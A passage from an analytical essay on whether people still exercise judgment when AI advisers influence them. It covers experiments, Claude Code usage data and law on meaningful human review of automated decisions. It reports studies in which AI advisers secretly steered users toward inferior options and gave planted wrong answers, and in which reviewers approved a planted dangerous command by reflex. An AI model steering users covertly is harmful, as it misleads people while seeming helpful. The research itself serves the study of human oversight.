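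Psychologists call this pull towards a first number anchoring, and KIberblick suggests that Claude Code had a similar effect. On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. (Coincidentally, 77% of participants also repeated its arguments.) Herdağdelen and colleagues think that many participants had no opinion yet. Anchoring describes those cases reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the participants who stated a view first and then abandoned it. Unlike an asking price, the agent's view also came with an argument that an analyst could examine and reuse.

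Experiments on choice blindness show that people can justify choices they never made. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenters used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the time, people did not notice the swap and gave reasons for liking the face in front of them, sometimes mentioning details that the face they had chosen did not have.

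The Greenfields analysts were not choice-blind in this sense, since they remembered most of their decisions correctly. But the photograph study is still relevant to how they explained those decisions. People can give fluent, specific reasons that played no part in their choice, so a good justification is weak evidence that the person weighed those reasons when deciding.

People also fail to notice an AI adviser's influence when following its advice harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be best. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they shifted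 preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, but between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. The neutral adviser scored higher, so people may have sensed that something was slightly wrong with the others.

In the Greenfields trial, an analyst who checked Claude Code's advice would have found a sound argument for an acceptable method, with no mistake that a careful reader could catch. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study, by contrast, could in principle have compared the options and discovered that the adviser was promoting a bad one.

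### Persuaded or going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along. Two analysts might both accept their agent's suggestion to weight the farms by production. One reads the argument, thinks about what the board needs and is convinced. The other accepts because she wants to finish. When the survey later asks for a reason, both can give the agent's argument, and the second may well do so because it is the only one she has heard. Their confidence doesn't distinguish them either, because the second analyst may trust the agent as much as the first trusts its argument.

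The conversations offer some evidence that participants often went along with the agent. On 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked for alternatives. This isn't conclusive, because they may have considered a decision without writing about it. The agent also gave them little to compare. Its influence lay in "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

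Even if the agent really persuaded the analysts, the worry would partly remain, because a persuaded analyst has exercised some judgment but has weighed mainly the reasons on one side. The flip rate also implies that most choices would have gone the other way if the agent had argued for the other option. Still, following the agent can be reasonable when two methods are about equally good, since a sound argument for either one is enough to justify using it, and someone with no strong preference loses nothing by taking advice.

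The board, however, hired an expert partly so that her knowledge and priorities would settle questions the data could not, and it got effectively arbitrary answers to several of them instead. Turner makes the related point that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered.

The trial is firm evidence that analysts deferred to the agent, but weaker evidence of silent delegation, which depends on what they knew. The agent was instructed to raise each decision openly, so most participants probably knew there was a decision to make, and someone who types "let's use your recommendation" has explicitly handed it over. But an analyst who is told "we should measure yield per hectare", with no mention of an alternative, may take it for a routine step.

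### Whether more expertise would help

All the participants worked in Python or R and had passed a test of causal inference. Of the group, 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, but nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, states that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference, such as one between the most and least experienced.

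The participants also knew the methods but not the subject. Analysts often work on unfamiliar subjects, but the trial provides little evidence about experts working in their own field. An agronomist who has argued about yields for twenty years would probably have a firm view on whether to measure them per hectare or per unit of cost, and might not give it up so easily.

A smaller study offers some evidence that expertise helps. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while completing the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often accepted a less complete result so that they could break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's work.

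The two findings are compatible. Iqbal's experts were looking for work that was wrong, and expertise helps with that because an invalid solution has a flaw to find. Neither option in the Greenfields decisions had such a flaw, and as KIberblick observes, a review that only looks for errors will not find a judgment call. Even an expert who checks well could therefore inspect every line of the agent's code and still let the agent choose the method.

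Skill does not always protect people, even when a question has a right answer. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the result counts against assuming that the best experts are the safest.

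### How far the result applies

The clearest difference from normal use is that the agent in the trial was told to take a side and argue for it. An ordinary assistant might offer both options or argue less firmly, and analysts might then follow it less often. But the instruction could also have made the agent's influence easier to resist, because the agent had to raise the decision openly. The trial can't show which effect is larger because it had no group whose agent wasn't assigned a side.

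The study used only one task, with synthetic data and a made-up client. No farmer would lose a service because an analyst chose carelessly, and nobody would have to defend the report before a real board. People might resist the agent's suggestions more when their name is on the result, or less at the end of a long working week, when the alternative is another hour of reading.

The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants, a third of the sample, had started, so registration doesn't fully rule out that early results influenced the choice of analysis. This hardly threatens the main finding, because a flip rate of 72 points would show up under almost any reasonable analysis, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the smaller effects.

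Much of the coverage also repeats a comparison that is weak evidence for the danger of working without AI. Of the 11 people who completed the analysis without the agent, six (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it (6%). Their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for those who used the agent. 新智元 reports that these 11 chose not to use AI, so this group was not formed by the random assignment that makes the main result convincing. People who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or motivation. The group is also so small that each person accounts for nine percentage points.

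Claude Code plausibly prevents coding mistakes, but the comparison can't show how many. Iqbal found that heavier delegation was associated with more invalid solutions, which suggests the opposite, though those participants also chose how much to delegate. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the error rates are the only part of the study that makes it look good, so they deserve at least as much scrutiny as the rest.

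The experiment assigned the agent's leanings at random, but the agent also has leanings of its own. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran it without any assigned views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Random leanings would lead different analysts to different methods, whereas a shared default could lead firms that use the same agent to send their boards the same choices. A board that paid for a second opinion might then take the match as confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews, where reviewers may be using the model they are supposed to assess.

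## How can one tell whether a person is still exercising judgment?

The Greenfields trial could measure the agent's influence because a coin flip determined which side the agent took. Ordinary offices don't randomize an assistant's advice this way, so an employer who wonders whether her analysts still weigh what an assistant gives them has to rely on things she can observe, such as how long they spend on a report or how much of it they change.

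Every sign that a person is exercising judgment is indirect, because other people can't see her weigh the reasons for and against an option, and no one, including her, can see whether she might have decided otherwise. Each of the five signs below can appear when she exercised no judgment and can be absent when she did.

| Sign | Suggests judgment where there was none | Misses judgment that took place |
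|---|---|---|
| Time spent | A reviewer leaves the draft open while she answers email | An expert sees at a glance that a familiar method fits |
| Edits and overrides | An editor swaps a few words out of habit and never considers the argument | A reviewer checks a good system's work and finds nothing to change |
| Rejecting bad advice | An analyst catches every arithmetic error but never questions the method | A patient weighs a plausible wrong answer but lacks the knowledge to fault it |
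| Giving reasons | An analyst repeats the agent's own argument | An experienced nurse weighs many small cues but can't put them into words |
| Making the same choice when the AI's lean changes | A manager ignores all advice and does what he did last year | A newcomer with no prior view weighs a good argument and accepts it |

### Time spent

A very short review time is good evidence that someone is not exercising judgment, since a person who approves a ten-page memo after four seconds has not read it. A longer time is much weaker evidence that an individual is exercising it. The Greenfields participant who spent more than 40 minutes reading and planning still gave way when the agent argued for something else.

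Time spent on a task is a better sign across large groups, if researchers have something to compare it with. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to manipulate a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders.

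Results from a separate set of placement tests suggest that students had not simply become quicker at word problems. Response times fell by 11.6% when nobody supervised the test but did not change under supervision. On questions about material from earlier study, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% with it, though the estimate of the fall is imprecise (2% to 44%). The platform did not record chatbot use, but it is hard to think of anything else that would explain this reversal.

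Rismanchian and colleagues treat the pattern as a sign of cognitive surrender across a whole population. It is good evidence that students did less of the thinking. But a student who pastes in her homework knows what she is handing over, so the delegation is explicit. Time spent also matters more in education than in most work, because the effort produces the learning. An accountant who halves the time she spends on a reconciliation may have lost nothing of value.

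### Edits and overrides

The rate at which people override a system depends on the system as well as on the people. If *p* is the share of its proposals that are bad, *h* the share of bad proposals that a reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good ones that she rejects, her override rate is

*r* = *p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Suppose 1% of proposals are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those and has an override rate of 1%. Someone who rejects 3% of proposals at random, without reading any, overrides three times as often. One should expect a careful person working with a good system to have a low override rate.

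Coding agents provide the best data on this problem because they often ask permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The company infers that many people approve permission requests by reflex. The contrast with plans only partly supports this, because a plan contains many judgment calls that a user may well disagree with, whereas most commands are routine and deserve approval.

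Measuring how many bad proposals people catch requires planting some. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks more like fatigue than a considered policy of trust. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the test measures *h* directly, which the 97% figure cannot do.

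### How experienced users supervise agents

People who have used an agent for a long time approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is the work Claude does between a user's prompt and its next stop.)

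Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and someone who doesn't approve each action may still be supervising well.

The other evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's work uninterrupted. This alone doesn't show that they have stopped exercising judgment, since most of the work may be fine. A more serious problem is that automatic approval removes the requests a user could have refused, so users can object only by interrupting. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may partly consist of objections that users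 would otherwise have made by refusing requests. Combined figures for refusals and interruptions would help settle this, but Anthropic does not report them.

Not every interruption is a judgment about the work. When Claude classified the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users with 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

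Two further findings support Anthropic's reading. Between August and December 2025, the company's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session on average to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It is reasonable to intervene less when there is less to correct. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, 15% of those that ran into trouble still ended in verified success when the user seemed expert at the task, compared with 4% for novices. This suggests that people who know their subject do intervene effectively. But a model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude, so the comparison is somewhat circular, and people who have used a tool for a long time are not necessarily experts at the task.

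The planted command can test whether experienced users who rely on automatic approval are monitoring the agent. If they are, they should interrupt more often when it does something wrong than when it doesn't. A higher overall interruption rate would not show whether they do.

### Faulty advice and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted bad advice in a series of reasoning problems. They add AI, as an external "System 3", to the common division of thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. A person can use System 3 in two very different ways.

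In cognitive offloading, the analyst hands a bounded task to a tool while continuing to reason herself, as when she decides which earnings to compare and has the agent calculate the averages. In cognitive surrender, she hands over the reasoning as well, as when she asks the agent whether the training programme worked and pastes the reply into her report. Surrender need not be silent, because she may know that she has left the whole question to the agent.

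The three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven problems from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems, selected at random, and the intuitive wrong answer on the others. It included a short explanation with each answer.

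In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was faulty. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of problems correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, including problems on which they didn't consult it. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more faulty answers.

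The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. Under this limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of problems right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group overrode faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest. So people can scrutinise advice more when they have a reason to, but even those given rewards and feedback accepted most of the wrong answers.

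Shaw and Nave then counted how often people had surrendered. They took the problems where a participant had consulted a faulty AI and sorted them by result.

- In 73.2% of cases the participant gave the AI's wrong answer, which they counted as surrender.
- In 19.7% the participant rejected it and answered correctly, which they counted as offloading.
- In 7.1% the participant rejected it and was wrong anyway, a "failed override".

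These categories don't match the definitions, because surrender and offloading differ in how a person thinks, but the count depends only on what she answered. Someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while someone who rejected it on a hunch and happened to be right counts as having offloaded. The method also can't show whether a person checked the AI when it was correct, since she would give the same answer either way.

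The 73.2% also includes people who would have been wrong without help, because the faulty advice was the same mistake that the problems are designed to provoke. A rough correction is possible for the first experiment, where access to a faulty AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, and participants consulted it on 52.8% of the problems. If access made no difference unless people consulted the chatbot, then consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 79.8% of cases in which people followed the faulty advice. In most of the other cases, they would probably have reached the same wrong answer alone, so although they may not have exercised much judgment, the AI was not the cause.

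### Saying "I don't know"

A person can exercise judgment by declining to answer, and none of the signs described so far would detect that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice makes people decline less often. Each participant faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

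In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with answers prepared in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. When they were reminded of the stakes before every question, they declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, the rates were 39% and 7%.

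In one experiment, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised people's confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. AI did not weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline to answer, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues had expected. That effect was small or absent both with and without AI. When AI was available, stakes led people to consult it somewhat less and to answer more accurately.

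A common objection to studies of reliance on AI is that following good advice is rational. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design avoids this objection because the advice was bad, so following it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This seems too strong, because whether it is sensible to rely on an adviser depends on what one has reason to believe about it. Most people's experience is that chatbots know a lot about films, and several leading models answered most of the study's questions correctly when the researchers tried them. In the experiments without stakes, wrong answers also carried no penalty, so participants had little reason to decline to answer once any answer was available.

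The experiments with money are harder to explain away. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering paid off on average only when the chance of being right was above one half. People with AI advice answered nearly every question and were right less than a fifth of the time. It may have been reasonable for them to trust a chatbot in general, but few seem to have considered whether it was likely to be right about details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

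Saying that the evidence doesn't settle a judgment call is the equivalent of saying "I don't know." An analyst may be less likely to tell the board that the evidence is inconclusive when she has a fluent argument for one option in front of her, though nobody has tested this.

### Reasons, and a change in the AI's lean

Shaw and Nave expected people who surrender to give shorter justifications, but an assistant can supply a full justification along with its answer, and many of the Greenfields analysts repeated what their assistant had given them. An evaluator would probably learn more by asking an analyst for something the assistant had not provided, such as the best case for the option she rejected or a fact that would change her mind. Even then, she could work out a good answer on the spot without having considered it when she made her decision.

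The flip rate measures whether the outcome changes when the AI's lean changes, which avoids the problem of borrowed reasons. It also works for judgment calls, where there is no wrong answer to plant. But it shows only whether the outcome could have been different because of the person, not whether she weighed anything. It also describes a group, so a flip rate of 72 points does not identify which analysts would have chosen differently. An employer cannot find out by rerunning last month's decision with an agent that leans the other way.

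### What real conversations reveal

Outside experiments, researchers can look for signs in what people write to an AI system. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it leaves a person with false beliefs, value judgments that are not authentically their own, or actions that do not fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, two parts of which concern delegated judgment.

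| Level | Value judgments | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user to clarify her own values | The user stays in charge, and the AI helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say | The user asks for direction on minor matters, such as whether to send a message now |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to say what is right or wrong | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions |
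| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations for both value judgments and actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. In the worst cases, people asked dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

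The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Such evidence that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Regret is a strong sign when it appears, but some users never return to the chat or never see their decision as a mistake. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs kept them. Satisfaction is no better a sign, because in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

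The scale is a limited measure of judgment. A user who asks "what should I do?" five times and then talks it over with her sister would get the same score as one who simply obeyed. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The scale is also much better at detecting explicit delegation than silent delegation. Someone who writes "tell me what to do" knows she is handing over a decision, while the analyst who asked for a tidier draft would leave hardly any trace of having done so.

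*Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference as harmful in itself. Patients are often right to defer to doctors, and children to their parents.

### Can relying on a better judge be an exercise of judgment?

Shaw and Nave likewise concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best thing to do. A person who chooses a reliable adviser has arguably exercised judgment, just as someone who can't assess a surgical technique may still choose her surgeon with care.

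Always following an AI's answer can be a sensible policy. If the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 34% of cases. The AI will be right in 27% of cases and the person in 7%, so when they disagree, the AI is right about 79% of the time. Unless she knows something particular about the case, she does best to follow the AI every time. All the signs in the table except giving reasons could then suggest that she had stopped thinking, even though her policy is more accurate than her unaided judgment.

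In *The Decision No One Authored*, Luke Walton argues that a person may control a decision without having authored it. For example, a recruiter uses a system that ranks applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer", which it learned to predict from the firm's past records. She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person responsible. But whom to hire, and on what grounds, is a contested question that looks settled by the time the ranking reaches her. She hasn't authored the decision because she never judged the terms in which the system posed it.

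On this view, a good record makes the problem worse, because the more often the system is right, the more reasonable it becomes to stop checking, even when its criteria for merit don't fit the job. Walton compares this with the space shuttle Challenger. A component had performed outside its tested limits on earlier flights and come back intact, and people took each safe return as evidence that exceeding those limits was safe.

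Walton does not think the recruiter's reliance can be defended by saying she would endorse the firm's definition of merit if asked, because she could endorse it without ever having thought about it. This is true even if the definition is right. In another of Walton's examples, a system sorts support tickets by how likely they are to escalate, and the operator may still have authored nothing even though nobody disputes what that means.

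A track record shows how often a system has been right about questions that have a right answer, such as which applicants will receive good performance reviews, but not whether the recruiter's firm should hire for good reviews. The analyst can likewise trust an agent to calculate crop yield per hectare, but she can't learn from its record of correct calculations whether a farming cooperative should prioritize yield or cost. Someone who relies on a proven system has exercised judgment about the system, but may have exercised none about the values built into its task.

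Walton's standard could still be too demanding. Accountants and doctors apply rules and guidelines they didn't write. Walton accepts that authorship can lie with whoever set the frame, provided that someone judged it suitable for the decision at hand. A software vendor's general definition of a "high performer" would not meet this condition, because nobody at the firm asked whether it suited the role. The condition seems right for contested questions like hiring. It is less persuasive for the support tickets, where everyone accepts the standard and a fresh judgment would change nothing.

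### Judgment exercised before the system runs

The people who design, test or instruct an AI system might exercise all the judgment its decisions need before it starts running. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers this possibility for military agents built on language models. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. These agents would combine drone footage, radar, intercepted messages and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. For example, a commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks holds a hostage and instruct it to work out which.

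One argument for relying on earlier judgment is that people already exercised it when they developed and tested the agent. International discussions of autonomous weapons increasingly accept that human control can be exercised before deployment, and nobody requires a human decision at every step. Davidovic agrees that such constant decisions are unnecessary but argues that human judgment can be too far removed from an outcome to serve its purpose. The minimum test is whether that judgment is a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened, meaning something one would ordinarily mention first if asked why it happened.

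Davidovic concludes that these agents fail the test. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals, reorder those as circumstances change, and interpret new information using what they have stored from earlier events. If a strike hits one truck and not another, the main reason will be how the agent combined the data, not anything the commander or the developers intended. Live supervision would not restore human judgment, because the supervisor would need another AI system to follow so much data.

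The argument is about what such agents would do, and Davidovic notes that nobody knows how far armed forces have gone in using them this way. The argument also depends on how one phrases the question. The commander's order explains well why the agent examined the trucks at all, but not why it picked that particular truck. Human subordinates interpret orders too, but a person's judgment still explains their choice.

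The test is useful outside war because it distinguishes instructions that settle a decision from instructions that only start one. If the analyst tells her agent to keep the dropouts in the sample, she has made that judgment call even if she never looks at the code, because her judgment explains why they are there. If she instead tells it to analyse the data as it thinks best, her judgment explains why there is an analysis but not why it came out as it did, so she has not made the call.

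When people approve an AI agent's actions in advance, the breadth of the approval helps show whether they exercised judgment about those actions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A rule that covers only the command for running a project's tests reflects a judgment about that command. But many users had allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. If the agent then deletes a folder, the rule explains why it didn't ask first, but doesn't show that the user had considered the deletion.

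## When does the law treat a human sign-off as a real decision?

A user who lets an agent run any command has approved actions she never considered. Courts and regulators face a similar problem when they must determine whether someone's formal sign-off on a decision about another person reflects any judgment.

Suppose an AI system at a bank ranks loan applications and recommends approving those above a cut-off and refusing the rest. A loan officer signs off 200 of these recommendations in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. Whether the law treats these as her decisions depends on where she works and on the consequences of the answer.

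### Article 22 of the GDPR

In 1978 France barred its courts from basing any decision that involved assessing a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a 1995 EU directive made this a general right, which has been in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018. The article restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for people or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

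A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Companies could easily evade Article 22 if paying someone to click "approve" meant that a decision was no longer "solely" automated. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities therefore required human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. Rijo concludes that Article 22 still applies when a reviewer rubber-stamps every score.

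The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that a human was in the loop. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court looked at the facts and found that the human reviews were only symbolic.

A much larger Uber case is less informative about sign-offs. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated, so it did not have to determine how much review would have been enough. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

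Whether Article 22 applies to the loan officer's decisions depends on what she does in her 18 seconds. If she reads only the ranking, the law probably treats the bank's decisions as automated, even though she signs them. That alone would not make them illegal, since the bank could try to rely on one of the exceptions. If it did, it would have to offer refused applicants a human review.

### When the score is the decision

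In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended Article 22 to an earlier step in the process. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

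Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

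The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had scored OQ. The bank would have to explain the score but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

If the loan officer's ranking comes from an outside agency, her review may matter less than she thinks, because the agency may have made the legally relevant decision before the file reached her. The concern about a gap is weaker if the bank built the ranking system itself, since the bank could then explain the system. In that case, whether Article 22 applied would probably depend on her part in the decision.

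As noted in a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The CJEU accepted that finding as given, so it did not have to explain how to prove it. A high rate of agreement with the score is weak proof of influence, as in the Greenfields trial, because a careful lender who had never seen the scores might refuse most of the same people. Cases where the score conflicts with other evidence would be more informative, such as an applicant with a low score who has just repaid everything. If the officer refuses those applicants too, without comment, the score is probably determining the outcome.

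### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* now counts a decision as solely automated when it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now fully automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain restricted.

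The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify. The Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. This test requires only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, so the loan officer would pass it without opening a file, because she could have rejected any of them.

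The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives more detail in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which lists five things a human should do or have.

| The ICO's draft criterion | The loan officer |
|---|---|
| Assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The timing is right if the bank tells applicants nothing until she signs, but 18 seconds is very little for a review |
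| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, if the software lets her reject a recommendation |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Yes on paper, but doubtful if her manager expects 200 files an hour |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Depends on the bank |
| Take into account the data and factors behind the decision | Unlikely, unless the files are very short |

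The officer might reply that 18 seconds is an average. If 150 applications were obvious and took six seconds each, she had 54 seconds for each of the other 50. This is a sensible way to divide an hour, but the ICO's draft requires a person to apply the criteria to every decision, and states that spot checks are not enough. The 50 closer cases might therefore pass while the 150 quick ones fail. The bank should also keep a record of how she was involved, and the timestamps in that record would count against the bank here.

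Work done before an application arrives does not count as involvement in the decision on it. The ICO excludes system designers because they cannot directly influence a particular outcome. But it treats a simple rule that a person sets in advance as that person's own decision. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept, the software that rejects other cards is only applying the shop's decision. This is similar to the distinction between instructions that settle a decision and instructions that only start one. A bank that refuses everyone under 18 has made that choice itself, but if it tells a model to find risky borrowers, it leaves the model to evaluate each person.

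The guidance is less helpful about how much review is enough. In one example, an attendance system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but it does not specify what the manager looked at, how long the review took, or whether the manager considered reasons for the lateness that the system could not record, such as a cancelled train.

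Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the regulator's view that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Requiring both conditions is fairer than relying on agreement alone, because a careful reviewer of a good system will agree with it most of the time. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. The officer could have demonstrated genuine assessment by writing a line of reasons on the harder files.

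The guidance is still provisional. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO will also draw on the guidance for a statutory code of practice.

The new UK approach may make token review less attractive. When the law prohibits automated decisions, a company has a strong reason to add a human who only appears to decide. A UK bank can instead admit that its system decides and provide the required safeguards. It still has some reason to pretend that a human decides, because the safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

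### What a reviewer must know, do and be able to change in California

California's privacy regulations define human involvement directly. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs or healthcare. A business avoids this description only if a person

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
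- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

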